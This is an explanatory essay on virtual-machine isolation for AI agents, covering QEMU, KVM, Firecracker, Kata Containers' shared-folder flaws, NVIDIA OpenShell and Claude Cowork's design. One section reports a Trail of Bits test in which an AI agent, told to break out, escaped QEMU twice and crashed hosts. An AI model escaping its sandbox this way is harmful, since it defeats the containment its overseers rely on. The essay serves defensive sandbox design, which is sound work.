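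The old devices were in the kernel for speed. Around 2007, operating systems used that interrupt controller so often that passing each request to a separate process would have been too slow. By 2014 they used it much less. Honig wanted to halve the amount of KVM open to attack while losing no more than 0.1% in performance, mostly by moving such code out of the kernel. The channel remains after such a move, but an attacker who exploits a mistake in it gains control of a process that the host can confine.

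### Taking the devices away

Three years before VENOM, Nguyen and colleagues had tried a more drastic remedy with Min-V, a research hypervisor that disabled every virtual device a cloud guest didn't need and then removed unneeded functions from the rest. This made it hard to start the guest, because ordinary versions of Windows and Linux look for old hardware when they boot.

They solved this with a technique they called delusional boot. As Microsoft had described it for Bunker-V, the guest starts on a separate machine that has all the old devices and no connection to the rest of the data centre. Once the operating system is running, it no longer needs those devices, so the guest can move to a normal server without them. A hostile guest could still attack the old devices during start-up, but it would break into a machine with nothing valuable on it.

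Min-V ran unmodified Linux and Windows, and the only slowdown was a small delay when a guest restarted. Bunker-V had cut the interfaces to its trusted code by 79%. A design like this would very likely have stopped VENOM, since the floppy drive was on Microsoft's list of things to remove. It helps less with storage and network cards, which have to stay. The 2026 flaw in VMware's virtual network card shows that these devices can be just as dangerous.

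By 2014 Google's cloud service ran on KVM with a virtual machine monitor that Google had written itself instead of using QEMU. Honig and Porter (2017), in *7 ways we harden our KVM hypervisor at Google Cloud*, explained that Google's monitor supported one processor architecture and relatively few devices, while QEMU supported a large range of both. Google's engineers could also test each component separately, which Honig and Porter said would have been extremely difficult in QEMU because its parts depended on each other so much.

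Google also removed an old mouse driver and some interrupt controllers from its version of KVM. VENOM did not affect the service. Honig and Porter added that their KVM had needed no critical security patch in the three years since the service's public trial began.

Google was advertising a product when it claimed "no history of security problems" as an advantage over QEMU, and such a record is easier to achieve with a new program that outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic drew nearly the opposite lesson from the failure of its own network proxy, that the layer you build yourself is the weakest. The two experiences may be compatible, because Google knew exactly which guests it had to support and had specialists who spent years looking for holes in KVM, half by reading code and half by automated testing. Most companies that run agents couldn't repeat that, but they can use a monitor that somebody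 else has kept small, such as Firecracker.

### What QEMU's developers now promise

QEMU still includes many devices, but its developers have become more specific about which configurations they will defend. Under QEMU's current security policy, a guest counts as isolated only if it runs with an accelerator, such as KVM or Apple's equivalent, and uses a machine type from a short list. The list has six types for ordinary PC processors (two that emulate complete PCs, a stripped-down one called microvm, and three for Xen) and one for 64-bit ARM processors.

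QEMU can also imitate the processor entirely in software. The developers don't treat bugs in that mode as security bugs, and they tell users not to rely on it for isolation, because much of the code was written without hostile guests in mind. From inside, such a guest looks much like any other, only slower, so someone who runs an agent in QEMU on a rented virtual machine could be using this mode without noticing. If the provider has turned off nested virtualization, which was the stopgap for Januscape, KVM isn't available and QEMU can only imitate the processor in software.

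The list of machine types is fairly new. Peter Maydell, a QEMU developer, explained that the project wanted to let people use KVM with a model of a particular development board without promising that all the board's virtual devices were safe against a hostile guest. Both PC designs that Matousek named in 2015 are on the list, so their machine type would not exclude a new flaw like VENOM from the policy.

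It might also fall outside because the developers now mark individual machines, accelerators and devices as "secure", and a flaw in one without the mark can't receive a CVE number. Further exclusions followed in 2026. Berrangé wrote in *docs*, a policy change proposed that July, that the aim was to record rules the project had mostly been applying already. For example, if guest root can only use a flaw to crash QEMU, the developers consider the damage self-inflicted and treat the flaw as an ordinary bug.

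These are sensible ways to ration a small team's time, but they change what the public record contains. Chandramouli, Singhal and colleagues (2019), at the US standards agency NIST, used the national vulnerability database to study later flaws in Xen and KVM. A similar study of QEMU in a few years would miss flaws in any device without the mark, so old devices would look safer than they are.

By default, QEMU allows machines and devices that lack the mark and gives no warning, but an operator can configure it to refuse them or give a warning.

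## Firecracker's short list of devices

QEMU's developers have to decide which of their many devices to defend. Amazon's engineers avoided most of that work in Firecracker by including only a few devices. A Firecracker guest could not have used VENOM, for example, because Firecracker has no code for a floppy drive.

If isolation tends to fail at the channels, a monitor with a few simple channels should fail less often. Firecracker is a good test case for this. Amazon open-sourced it in November 2018 and uses it for two of its cloud services, Lambda and Fargate.

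### Why Amazon wrote its own monitor

A Lambda customer uploads a small program, called a function, and Amazon runs it whenever some event requires it. Amazon doesn't know what the function will do, and it wants to run many customers' functions on one computer because that is cheaper. Amazon's engineers presented their design for doing this in *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020). They describe the usual choice as one between virtual machines, which are secure but have high overhead, and containers, which have low overhead but are less secure. They considered that choice unacceptable for a cloud provider.

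At first, Lambda gave each customer a virtual machine and used containers inside it to separate that customer's functions. *Firecracker* (2020), a summary of the paper with the same title, explains that this arrangement made it harder to pack work efficiently onto each computer. The containers also forced Amazon to choose between blocking risky system calls and supporting programs that needed them. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), customers also wanted faster scaling and shorter delays, which Amazon couldn't provide on traditional virtual machines.

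Memory was a large part of the problem. A server may have a terabyte of it, and the smallest Lambda function uses 128 megabytes, so about 8,000 functions could fit. But QEMU needs about 131 megabytes per guest on top of the guest's own memory, which for 8,000 guests would fill the server. Firecracker needs about 3 megabytes per guest, or 24 gigabytes for all 8,000. It starts a guest in about 0.1 seconds, or 0.15 seconds including the time to process the request.

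Brooker (2025), one of the paper's authors, looked back on why the team chose virtual machines instead of keeping containers and trying to make them safer. In his view, the main security benefit is that the critical boundary moves from the operating system to the processor's own support for virtual machines and some comparatively simple software. In Firecracker, that software is KVM plus the monitor, and Amazon's engineers could simplify only the monitor.

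They could do so because they knew what their guests would need. In a comment under LWN's *The Firecracker virtual machine monitor*, someone who appears to be Anthony Liguori, another of the authors, listed helpful assumptions, such as never having to run Windows, hand a physical device to a guest, or keep a guest running for more than a day. QEMU's developers can't assume any of these.

### The original devices

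Amazon's engineers built Firecracker from a copy of crosvm, removing more than half of its code. Their conference slides, *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications* (2020), report that Firecracker had 96% fewer lines than QEMU. It had no BIOS, the program that starts up an ordinary PC, and no PCI, the standard connection for a PC's expansion cards. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines, compared with more than a million for QEMU and KVM together. This comparison slightly favors Firecracker because it also needs KVM, which isn't included in the 50,000.

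AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* described three devices: a network card, a disk and a keyboard controller with one button, which lets the host tell the guest to shut down or restart. Unixism's *how aws firecracker works a deep dive* (2019) also lists a serial console, a text terminal useful for debugging. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) puts the serial console at under 250 lines of code and the virtio code for the network card and disk at under 1,400.

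Firecracker's short list covers only the devices that run in Firecracker's own process, where a mistake is easier to contain. According to Unixism, a guest also has interrupt controllers and a timer, which KVM emulates inside the host's kernel. Honig's team at Google found one of its KVM flaws in an emulated interrupt controller.

### Restrictions on the monitor

Amazon's engineers also planned for an attacker who breaks into Firecracker itself. A separate program, the jailer, starts first and does the few jobs that need administrator rights, such as limiting Firecracker's resources and restricting what it can see of the computer. The jailer then gives up those rights and starts Firecracker as an unprivileged process. Each guest has its own Firecracker process, so an attacker who breaks into one doesn't automatically get access to the others.

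A filter in the host's kernel then limits which system calls Firecracker can make. Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020), in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, counted 36 permitted calls out of about 350. A stricter version of the filter also checks the values that Firecracker passes with each call. QEMU with KVM needs up to 270 calls. An attacker who takes over Firecracker still has to find a flaw in the host's kernel that those 36 calls can reach, or in something else the process can use.

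Firecracker also limits the speed of the network card and disk. Each limiter works like a bucket of tokens that refills at a steady rate. Every operation uses tokens, and when the bucket is empty the guest has to wait. This stops one guest from taking all the host's time with endless requests. The engineers put the limits in Firecracker because, in their words, "we do not trust the guest to implement its own limits."

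Downloading Firecracker doesn't necessarily give an operator all this protection. The jailer is a separate program that the operator has to run, and a Firecracker change log lists an option to turn off the default system-call filters.

### A disk instead of a folder

Firecracker's most important design decision for AI agents was to give the guest a virtual disk and no shared folder. *Firecracker* (2025), a reader's notes on the paper, explains that file systems are complex and that this complexity creates a security risk.

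A virtual disk passes the host only requests for numbered blocks, so Firecracker has little to check. It must confirm that the requested blocks are on the disk and that the memory addresses are valid.

A shared folder requires the host to handle much more than a virtual disk does, including file names, links, owners and permissions. VMware's 2008 flaw was a mistake in checking file paths. A virtual disk can't have this flaw because the guest never sends the host a path.

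A virtual disk also limits excess authority, because the agent gets whatever the owner copied onto it and nothing else.

Lambda's customers had little need for a folder that both host and guest can edit, since they upload a finished program and collect its result over the network. Its absence matters much more to a developer using a coding agent, because someone has to copy the project onto the guest's disk before the agent starts and copy the changed files off afterwards. If the developer edits the project in the meantime, someone also has to combine the two versions.

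There are partial substitutes for a shared folder. According to its documentation, Firecracker lets an operator replace the file behind a virtual disk while the guest is running. Tools can also copy files over the network or vsock. But none of these methods works like an ordinary folder, and a file-copying service adds another program that must interpret data from the guest.

The easiest way to read the agent's disk from the host is to open it with the host kernel's file-system code, but that code then has to interpret a disk on which a hostile guest could have written every block. Amazon's engineers were trying to avoid this exposure. It is safer to open the disk in a second guest and copy only the wanted files from there. Transferring files by disk also doesn't protect a developer who wrongly trusts the agent's output. A harmful program that the agent leaves in the project is still dangerous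 if the developer runs it on the host.

Disk access was also slow in the first versions. The 2020 paper reported about 13,000 operations a second on hardware that could do more than 340,000. For small reads, that is 52 megabytes a second instead of over a gigabyte. This may not slow a short Lambda function much, but installing software packages and compiling a project involve many small files. The engineers expected to narrow the gap.

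### Requests for more devices

In *Building the virtualization stack of the future with rust-vmm*, Firecracker's developers report that once the code was public, people asked for more features, including support for graphics processors. The developers considered some of the requests reasonable but outside Firecracker's goals. They responded by helping to start rust-vmm, a shared collection of components from which other people could build monitors with different features. They could then leave a device out of Firecracker without denying it to users of other monitors.

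Firecracker could have had file sharing early on. In March 2019 Stefan Hajnoczi, a virtio-fs developer, told the mailing list of Kata Containers, a system that runs containers inside virtual machines, that another developer had virtio-fs working with Firecracker. In *Early access virtio-fs for Kata*, Hajnoczi (2019) expected that both of the virtual machine monitors Kata used at the time would support it. More than seven years later, *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) found that Kata still had no shared-folder option with Firecracker, although it did with QEMU and a third monitor, Cloud Hypervisor. The working version from 2019 suggests that the obstacle wasn't technical.

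*Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020) also treats the omission of file sharing, USB and graphics processors as a security decision. The omitted file-sharing protocol was 9P, which is older than virtio-fs.

Firecracker's developers later added some devices, including a vsock device by 2020. A Firecracker FAQ also lists a memory balloon, which lets the host take back memory that the guest isn't using. Later documentation includes an entropy device, which supplies the guest with random numbers. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) counted seven devices in Firecracker, 16 in Cloud Hypervisor and more than 40 in QEMU.

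The balloon and entropy devices do narrow jobs. Vsock is more open-ended, since what the guest can ask for depends on the service listening on the host. An operator could use vsock to build a file-sharing service with all the risks of a shared folder, without adding to Firecracker's short list of devices.

### Mistakes in a small program

In 2019, Amazon disclosed a serious buffer overflow in Firecracker's vsock device, which was still new. The flaw, CVE-2019-18960, affected versions 0.18.0 and 0.19.0. A guest with a vsock device could crash its Firecracker process and might have been able to do worse. Amazon fixed the flaw in a corrected version of Firecracker. Guests without the device were not exposed, so leaving out an unneeded channel protected users in this case.

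This was the same general kind of mistake as VENOM, even though Amazon's engineers wrote Firecracker in Rust, a programming language that normally prevents it. Rust checks that a program stays inside the memory set aside for each piece of data. But a monitor has to read and write the guest's memory at addresses the guest supplies. Rust doesn't fully cover this, so the programmer has to write some of the checks correctly by hand.

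The network card and the disk have needed similar repairs. Firecracker's developers fixed an off-by-one error in the disk device's check on memory addresses. In the network device, they added a missing check on the size of outgoing data. Without it, a misbehaving driver in the guest could make the Firecracker process use more of the host's memory, according to a later change log. The developers don't describe either mistake in the change logs as a way to escape. Still, all three devices that carry data between guest and host have needed a better check on something the guest sends, and two of them share fewer than 1,400 lines of code. A small program has fewer places for mistakes and is easier to review, but its developers make the same kinds of mistakes.

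Data can leak even when the devices have no bugs. Modern processors predict what a program will do next, and traces of those predictions can reveal another program's data. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* notes that Rust offers no protection against this, and that Firecracker depends on defences in the host's kernel and the processor. Amazon publishes recommended settings for these defences, but anyone who runs Firecracker on their own computer has to apply them themselves.

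### How much of the host's kernel is still in use

A tiny monitor is less impressive if the guest can still make the host's kernel do a lot of work. Anjali and colleagues (2020) measured this for Firecracker, ordinary Linux containers and gVisor, Google's alternative for running untrusted programs. gVisor places a program called Sentry between the application and the host. Sentry imitates a Linux kernel and handles most system calls itself, so few reach the host's kernel. A separate helper opens files on the host for Sentry. Farrow (2020) notes that Firecracker has no equivalent helper because its guests use a disk image.

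The researchers ran four simple tests on each system, for ten minutes each. The tests did calculations, sent data over a network, requested and released memory, and wrote files. A tool recorded which lines of the host kernel's source code ran at least once, out of about 806,000. The last two columns here add up figures from the researchers' diagrams for single tests:

| | System calls allowed | Host kernel lines run, all tests | KVM lines run, calculation test | File-system lines run, file test |
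|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with no isolation | no special limit | 63,163 | not given | not given |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 | 6,071 | 13,594 |
| Linux container | all but 44 | 90,595 | 16 | 19,468 |
| gVisor | 53, or 68 with the host's networking | 91,161 | 3,521 | 19,963 |

Firecracker used about 15% less of the host's kernel than containers did, but 23% more than a program with no isolation. That is a surprisingly small gain for a design that gives every guest its own kernel. gVisor used slightly more of it than containers did, because many of the calls that Sentry handles still end in the same kernel code.

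The KVM column explains part of the result. Firecracker avoids some of the code that containers use for networking and files, but it needs code for running virtual machines that containers hardly use. Januscape, the flaw that might let a guest take over the host, was in KVM. Moving from containers to Firecracker therefore changes which kernel flaws an operator must worry about and reduces their number.

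The file-system column gives some support for choosing a virtual disk over a shared folder. Firecracker used about 30% less file-system code than containers, and none of the code that combines several folders into one, which containers and gVisor both needed. It still used thousands of lines, because the virtual disk is itself a file on the host. The researchers didn't test Firecracker with a shared folder, so the figures don't show how much safer the disk made it.

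The study probably understates Firecracker's advantage, because it recorded the code that ordinary work used, while an attacker looks for code that ordinary work doesn't use. A hostile program in a container can try about 300 system calls directly, whereas a hostile Firecracker guest must first break into the Firecracker process and can then make only 36. Firecracker also used the kernel less often. In the memory test, containers ran one central function more than a million times, and Firecracker ran it 3,741 times.

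Anjali and colleagues said that such tests give only a hint about security and that stronger claims would require measuring all the code each system could reach. They didn't test QEMU, so the study can't show how much Firecracker's short list of devices helps compared with QEMU's long one.

### An agent that tried to get out

There is one direct comparison of the two, from August 2026. A researcher at the security company Trail of Bits gave an AI agent a virtual machine and told it to break out and read a file on the host. The agent used GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model to which the company had early access. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes what happened as the researcher kept updating the host, which used QEMU and KVM:

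| State of the host | Where the flaws were | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stable version of Linux, not fully updated | Host kernel | The host locked up before the escape was complete |
| All the updates that version offered | Networking library | The agent escaped |
| Newest QEMU and networking library, with only the needed features | Machine monitor, host kernel and networking library | The agent escaped |

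Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but the first attempt crashed the host without getting the agent out. The researcher was sure it would have worked with more revision. Two complete escapes are alarming enough, especially the last. The agent worked on that one for about 12 hours and found three previously unreported flaws.

The researcher then ran the agent against Firecracker. The agent locked up the host again, through flaws in the host's kernel that Linux developers had already fixed in newer versions, but it didn't escape. The researcher thought it might have escaped with more time, but considered Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target."

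This fits fairly well with the idea that channels are the weak point. The second escape needed only the networking library, which handles the guest's traffic on the host, and the third needed faults in both channel code and the kernel. Firecracker doesn't have QEMU's large collection of devices, and it doesn't use this library because it passes network traffic to the host's kernel. The agent also found a flaw in QEMU's display code that it couldn't use because the researcher had turned the display off.

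But the kernel had a part in every attempt except the second. It was the only component at fault in the first attempt and in the Firecracker run, and removing more of Firecracker's devices would not have fixed it. A crash is also a failure, even if nothing leaks. A developer can restart a desktop computer, but on a cloud server with thousands of guests, one customer's agent would have stopped everyone else's work.

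The test is weak evidence about how much safer Firecracker is. One person ran it on one computer with one model. Trail of Bits doesn't give the length of the Firecracker run or its settings, so the agent may have had much less time than the 12 hours it spent on QEMU. Trail of Bits also doesn't say whether the jailer was in use. The computer's kernel was missing known fixes, which makes the crash less surprising.

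Two features of the set-up probably helped the agent. First, the researcher had turned off the host's protections against processor leaks, which should stay on when a computer runs hostile guests. The agent tried to read the host's memory this way, but found the method too unreliable and didn't use it in either escape. Second, the agent program started on the host and connected to the guest from there, so that it would be easier to restart after a crash. The researcher planned to check any successful escape for cheating, but an agent that starts on the host may still find it easier to learn exactly which software it has to defeat than one confined to the guest from the beginning.

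The flaws in the ordinary QEMU machine were real, and a better-run test wouldn't make them disappear. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted the findings and said that using a virtual machine to contain an agent "won't work." That conclusion is broader than the test supports, since a Firecracker guest is also a virtual machine and the agent stayed inside it.

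Trail of Bits recommends Firecracker as a start, together with fast updates, fewer permissions, active monitoring and a time limit. Amazon's engineers already limited how long their machines could run, mainly to keep them in a known state. A time limit also helps contain an agent, because one that needs 12 hours to find a way out can't do it in a guest that runs for one hour. This works only if the agent can't save its progress in a folder or disk shared with the next guest and continue there.

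## Shared directories in Kata Containers and NVIDIA OpenShell

Firecracker's developers could leave out shared folders because Lambda's customers hardly needed them. But people choose Kata Containers because they already work with containers, which routinely use files from the host, and want a stronger boundary without changing how they work.

### Why containers need the host's files

Kata runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines, which Open Source Watch describes as a way to keep the usual container workflow but with stronger isolation. Each virtual machine holds one container or a few that belong together. Kubernetes, the usual system for running containers on many computers, calls such a group a pod.

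The host's kernel can give an ordinary container access to any folder on the host with almost no extra work, and container tools depend on this. A container's programs, its network settings and the passwords its operator gives it usually sit in host folders. A database in a container often keeps its data in a host folder called a volume, so that deleting the container doesn't delete the data.

Kata Containers runs containers in a virtual machine with a separate kernel from the host's, so it has to pass the files they need from the host to the guest. Its guide to virtio-fs lists volumes, passwords, configuration files and the container's whole root file system among the things it can share this way.

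The same guide recommends avoiding a file system shared between a trusted host and an untrusted container, but says this is not always feasible. Kata's developers prefer to give the guest a virtual disk or a physical storage device, much as Firecracker's engineers do.

Kata's developers nevertheless made file sharing the default. In version 1.7 they used 9P, which began as a network protocol. They acknowledged that it was slow and might not fully follow POSIX, the standard for how files behave on Unix-like systems, so some programs might not work properly. The same version offered virtio-fs as an experiment, at the user's own risk. According to its website, virtio-fs began at Red Hat, and Kata's community helped develop it. Version 2.0 made virtio-fs the default and kept the advice against sharing.

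### A build ten times faster

In February 2026, a developer writing a virtio-fs driver for the FreeBSD operating system compared it with FreeBSD's existing 9P driver by copying the Redis source code into a shared folder and building it there. This took 42 seconds with virtio-fs and 7 minutes 30 seconds with 9P.

The 9P driver apparently had no cache in the guest, so the guest had to send every lookup to the host, even though building a program means looking up many of the same files repeatedly. A 9P driver with a cache might do much better, so the result reflects these two drivers more than the protocols. The virtio-fs driver wasn't at its fastest either, because the developer hadn't turned on full caching of writes.

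The test covered one project on one computer, and the person who ran it had written the faster driver. But the gap is large enough that someone who builds a project dozens of times a day will want virtio-fs despite advice to avoid shared folders.

The virtio-fs driver was also much smaller, at 795 lines compared with 4,192, because it reused FreeBSD's existing FUSE code. That makes it easier to maintain, but the host's safety depends on the file server.

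### Why the file server is hard to confine

Caching makes the file server's job harder because the guest may reuse the number that stands for a file long after virtiofsd issued it. Somebody may have renamed the file by then, so virtiofsd needs a reliable way to find it. The simplest way is to keep the file open, but if the guest caches a large project, this can leave a very large number of files open. virtiofsd's documentation gives a default limit of as many as a million.

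A file handle avoids this. It is an identifier that the host's kernel can turn back into an open file, so virtiofsd doesn't have to keep the file open. But to use handles, virtiofsd needs a privilege that lets it read files regardless of their permissions.

Developers of Spectrum, an operating system that uses virtual machines to isolate programs, discussed this problem in September 2025. Obenour (2025) explained that the most efficient arrangement is to give virtiofsd that privilege on the host and let it make all decisions about access. But a handle can refer to a file outside the shared folder, and with the privilege, virtiofsd can open any file on a file system that supports handles, whatever the file's permissions. An attacker who took over virtiofsd could therefore read files outside the shared folder.

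Obenour concluded that virtiofsd can't be confined if it uses handles for all file access. She didn't think Landlock, a Linux feature that limits which files a program can use, would solve the problem. SELinux, a system of access rules, might work but would be much more complicated.

Obenour saw two options for running virtiofsd without handles. One was to turn off caching, which would probably lose much of the speed that made virtio-fs attractive in the FreeBSD test. The other was to let virtiofsd accumulate open files, which she called an effective resource leak. Handles are off by default in virtiofsd. This seems the right default when the guest is hostile, because running out of resources is usually less serious than exposing the host's files.

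Alyssa Ross, another Spectrum developer, was more cautious about adding confinement. Spectrum has to trust services like virtiofsd anyway, so Ross considered confinement a second line of defence that isn't worth having if it increases the attack surface. Her example was user namespaces, the Linux feature that lets virtiofsd run as a simulated administrator. They have been a steady source of kernel flaws, and Ross thought it might be better to turn them off entirely.

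Virtiofsd can also confine itself. In its strictest mode, the shared folder becomes the root of virtiofsd's file system, and virtiofsd has no access to the host's network. An operator can choose a weaker mode or turn confinement off.

There can be a good reason to turn off virtiofsd's sandbox. In a 2022 discussion on the developers' mailing list, *virtiofsd*, a user wanted to run the file server inside a container whose security policy blocked user namespaces. One developer doubted that it needed more confinement there, because the container already limited what it could access. That reasoning doesn't apply to a file server that runs on the host as root.

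### Kata's 2026 advisories

Kata ran virtiofsd in that way. Bombo (2026) announced the flaw for Kata's vulnerability team on May 21, 2026, in *CVE-2026-47243*. Kata has two runtimes, the programs that start and manage its virtual machines. The newer one gave virtiofsd full administrator rights on the host and turned off its confinement and system-call filter. An attacker with root in the guest could therefore make virtiofsd act outside the shared folder and then become root on the host. OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) rates the flaw at 9.2 out of 10. Kata fixed it in version 3.31.0.

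The affected versions are less clear. Bombo names version 3.30 of the newer runtime, while OSV, a public database of flaws, lists every release before 3.31.0, going back as far as 1.9.3. The list is probably that long because OSV has no record of when the flaw first appeared. It is safest to treat any version before 3.31.0 that uses the newer runtime as affected.

This is the same general kind of mistake as VMware's shared-folder flaw of 2008, which also let a guest use locations outside the folder. Kata's newer runtime and the current virtiofsd are both written in Rust, but Rust's memory checks don't prevent this kind of mistake, because a program can handle its memory correctly and still use the wrong file. Virtiofsd's strictest confinement probably would have helped, because it makes the shared folder virtiofsd's root, which would have left it no route to the rest of the host's files.

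Virtiofsd had an implementation fault that let it accept a request it should have refused. It also had far more authority than it needed to share one folder, which made the fault much more serious.

Kata runs a container inside the virtual machine, so an agent with root in its container doesn't necessarily have root in the guest. To get it, the agent may first have to get past the container's restrictions.

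According to a second advisory, OSV's *CVE-2026-44210* (2026), Kata's default configuration let people who create pods change virtiofsd's startup options, which they could use to escape from the virtual machine. The flaw was rated lower, at 5.8, and version 3.31.0 fixed it too. Here the excess authority was in the control interface, because an operator who lets other people submit jobs to a cluster normally doesn't mean to let them reconfigure a program on the host.

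Both flaws came from how Kata started or configured its file server, and neither required the guest to defeat the hypervisor. This is good evidence that channels are the weak point. The first flaw, at least, also fits Anthropic's view that the newest, home-made layer is the most likely to fail, because that flaw was in a runtime that Kata had not yet made its default.

That changed in July 2026 with Kata 4.0, which made the Rust runtime the default. Cloud Native Now's *Rust Rewrite Readies Kata Containers for Agent Sandboxing* reports that the older Go runtime will get bug and security fixes at least until version 5.0. Operators who had kept the old default were probably not exposed to the first flaw, and those who moved to 4.0 got the Rust runtime with the fix already included.

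### Copying files in OpenShell

NVIDIA took a more restrictive approach in OpenShell, its open-source program for running AI agents in sandboxes. NVIDIA says it designed OpenShell to keep agents capable while enforcing explicit limits on what they can access. A sandbox can be a Docker or Podman container, a Kubernetes pod, or a microVM.

In spring 2026 the microVM on Macs used virtio-fs only for the guest's own system files. To work on a project, a user had to upload a copy to the sandbox and download the results. According to NVIDIA's *Manage Sandboxes*, the download command refuses any path that leads outside the agent's workspace, even through a link, before transferring any data.

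Nothing the agent writes reaches the host until the user asks for it, which gives the user a chance to inspect the files first.

One user asked NVIDIA to allow more shared folders on the microVM for long sessions in which an agent needs continuing access to someone's files. The user took the limit to be a deliberate security decision and proposed an exception for people running a sandbox on their own desktop. Copying the files instead is difficult because a home folder can contain hundreds of gigabytes and nobody knows in advance which files the agent will need. The two copies also have to be kept in sync.

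The user had already built a small file service on the host as a substitute, which the sandbox could contact over the network. It allowed access only to the home folder, blocked sensitive places such as browser profiles, and accepted a short list of commands. But it added about 100 milliseconds to every file operation, or almost 17 minutes for 10,000 operations in a row. Ordinary development tools also couldn't use the service as if it were a folder.

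The request's main security argument was that sharing another folder would involve the same code and the same trust, because the guest already used virtio-fs for its system files. This is largely right for implementation faults, since a hostile guest could already send requests to the file server. It is wrong for excess authority, because a guest's system files contain little that is private, while a home folder may contain passwords, keys and personal documents.

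The user suggested making extra folders read-only by default and using lists of permitted and forbidden locations. The guest would enforce those lists, partly through Landlock, but guest root can remove restrictions that the guest's kernel enforces. Sharing a smaller folder or having the host enforce the read-only setting would be safer.

### The maintainers' reasons

OpenShell's maintainers had recently explained their position in reply to a separate request about Docker containers. On May 13, 2026, ericcurtin proposed in *feat(cli): add --volume flag for host directory bind mounts in Docker sandboxes* to let users mount a host folder in a sandbox so that a coding agent could edit a project directly.

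Drew Newberry, a maintainer who writes as "drew", hesitated over shared folders because they wouldn't work with every kind of sandbox, they would expose a new part of the host to attack, and differences between macOS and Linux could cause unexpected problems. Newberry preferred that agents fetch a project from a service such as GitHub and send the changes back there.

The proposal contained an example of the third problem. When Docker on a Mac shared a host folder, OpenShell's file restrictions stopped the agent from listing the folder's contents, even when a rule allowed it. The proposed fix was to stop restricting folder listings but keep the limits on reading and writing files. An agent could then have seen the names of files it couldn't open.

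ericcurtin replied that sending a whole project back and forth was too slow for work on a local machine, and that people would choose other sandboxing tools if OpenShell required it. This is a serious objection. A restriction protects nobody who avoids it by switching to a less careful product, or by running the agent with no sandbox at all.

Newberry still wanted the sandbox to hold the main copy of the agent's work, but was considering an "escape hatch" for settings specific to one kind of sandbox. On June 10, *feat(drivers): support docker and podman config mounts* (drew, 2026) added one for Docker and Podman. The first draft left out host folders, but the final version allows them if the operator turns the feature on. They are read-only unless the user chooses otherwise.

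NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers*, the manual for these settings, warns that a shared host folder can defeat OpenShell's controls. OpenShell blocks shared folders over certain sensitive locations in the sandbox, but NVIDIA says these checks don't make sharing safe.

The manual lists no such option for the microVM. It also describes a microVM that starts from a read-only disk and writes its changes to a second disk, so the guest no longer seems to need virtio-fs even for its system files. If so, the argument that another shared folder would only extend an existing channel no longer applies.

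OpenShell therefore offers host folders to containers, which normally have the weaker boundary, but not to microVMs. This makes some sense on Linux, where the host's kernel can show a folder to a container without a separate file server, so the main added risk is what the agent can do with the files. A microVM would need virtio-fs or something like it. The difference is smaller on a Mac, because Docker and Podman run their Linux containers inside a virtual machine, and a shared folder has to cross that boundary too.

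OpenShell's rules don't cover every shared file system beneath it. NVIDIA's Kubernetes instructions use Kata as the example runtime for a sandbox running Claude. An operator who follows that example with Kata's default settings may have virtio-fs between the agent's guest and the host without asking OpenShell to share a folder.

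## Claude Cowork's virtual machine and the Mac it ran on

OpenShell's maintainers kept host folders out of their microVM, but Anthropic built Claude Cowork around a shared folder because the product is meant to work on files people already have. Cowork came out as a preview on January 12, 2026. It does office tasks such as turning a folder of contracts into a list of renewal dates, and Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* reports that more than 90% of its use is not software development.

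### Why office workers got a virtual machine

Claude Code at first relied on its users, most of them programmers, to approve risky commands. Anthropic didn't think an office worker should have to judge a command that finds and deletes files, so it wanted a boundary that was always on and didn't depend on the user's expertise.

The first version of Cowork ran in a full virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic used the operating system's built-in hypervisor, which on a Mac is part of Apple's Virtualization framework. The guest ran Linux. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, an outside study of the program's files and logs, found that the guest had four processor cores and 4 gigabytes of memory. Each session had its own user account in the guest, and the guest erased its session disk at each startup.

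The user chose a folder for Claude to work in. Anthropic offered three access modes: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. The third prevents accidental deletion, a common problem, but an agent with write access can presumably still overwrite a file with something useless. Companies can also limit which folders their employees may connect. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access*, a manual for third-party deployments, explains that the software follows any links before checking a folder's real location. Core Security drew the same lesson from VMware's flaw in 2008, that software should check a path only after all conversions are done.

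Anthropic kept the user's credentials in the Mac's keychain, where macOS stores passwords. The guest received only a token with reduced rights that worked for one session, and Anthropic could cancel it without affecting the user's login. An attacker who took over the guest would find no lasting credentials there unless the user had left some in the connected folder.

An egress filter limited the guest's network access to a list of approved domains. According to Pluto Security, a restriction on system calls stopped the agent's commands from opening network connections directly. The commands had to send their traffic through a proxy, a program that forwards requests, and software on the host checked each destination against the list.

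Anthropic counts six main protections in this design. It enforced two of them outside the guest's kernel, so they would still work if the agent gained root access in the guest. These two may be vsock and the hypervisor, which Anthropic says elsewhere in the same account guard the connected folder. The other four depended on the guest's kernel, and Anthropic kept them minimal because it expected the outer two to provide most of the protection.

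Pluto Security's findings match that description. The guest's main service, coworkd, ran as root with several optional safeguards turned off, and the guest's firewall had no rules. Pluto Security concluded that the security boundary was the virtual machine itself, not anything inside it.

That guest design is sound if root in the guest can reach nothing on the host beyond what the user chose to share. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the guest had access to the user's chosen folder and Claude's own settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible."

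### What moved back to the Mac

At first the whole agent ran in the guest, including the agent loop, the program that sends the conversation to the model and carries out the tool calls the model returns. No program on the host could grant Claude an exception, so persuasive text or a tired user's click could not lead to one. Anthropic contrasted this with Claude Code, where a program outside the sandbox decides whether to confine each command.

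The weakness of this arrangement was that if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all, and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host but kept running Claude's commands and code in the guest. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, file and web tools in this newer design keep working when the virtual machine fails, while commands return an error. Organisations that had joined during the preview stayed on the older design until Anthropic migrated them.

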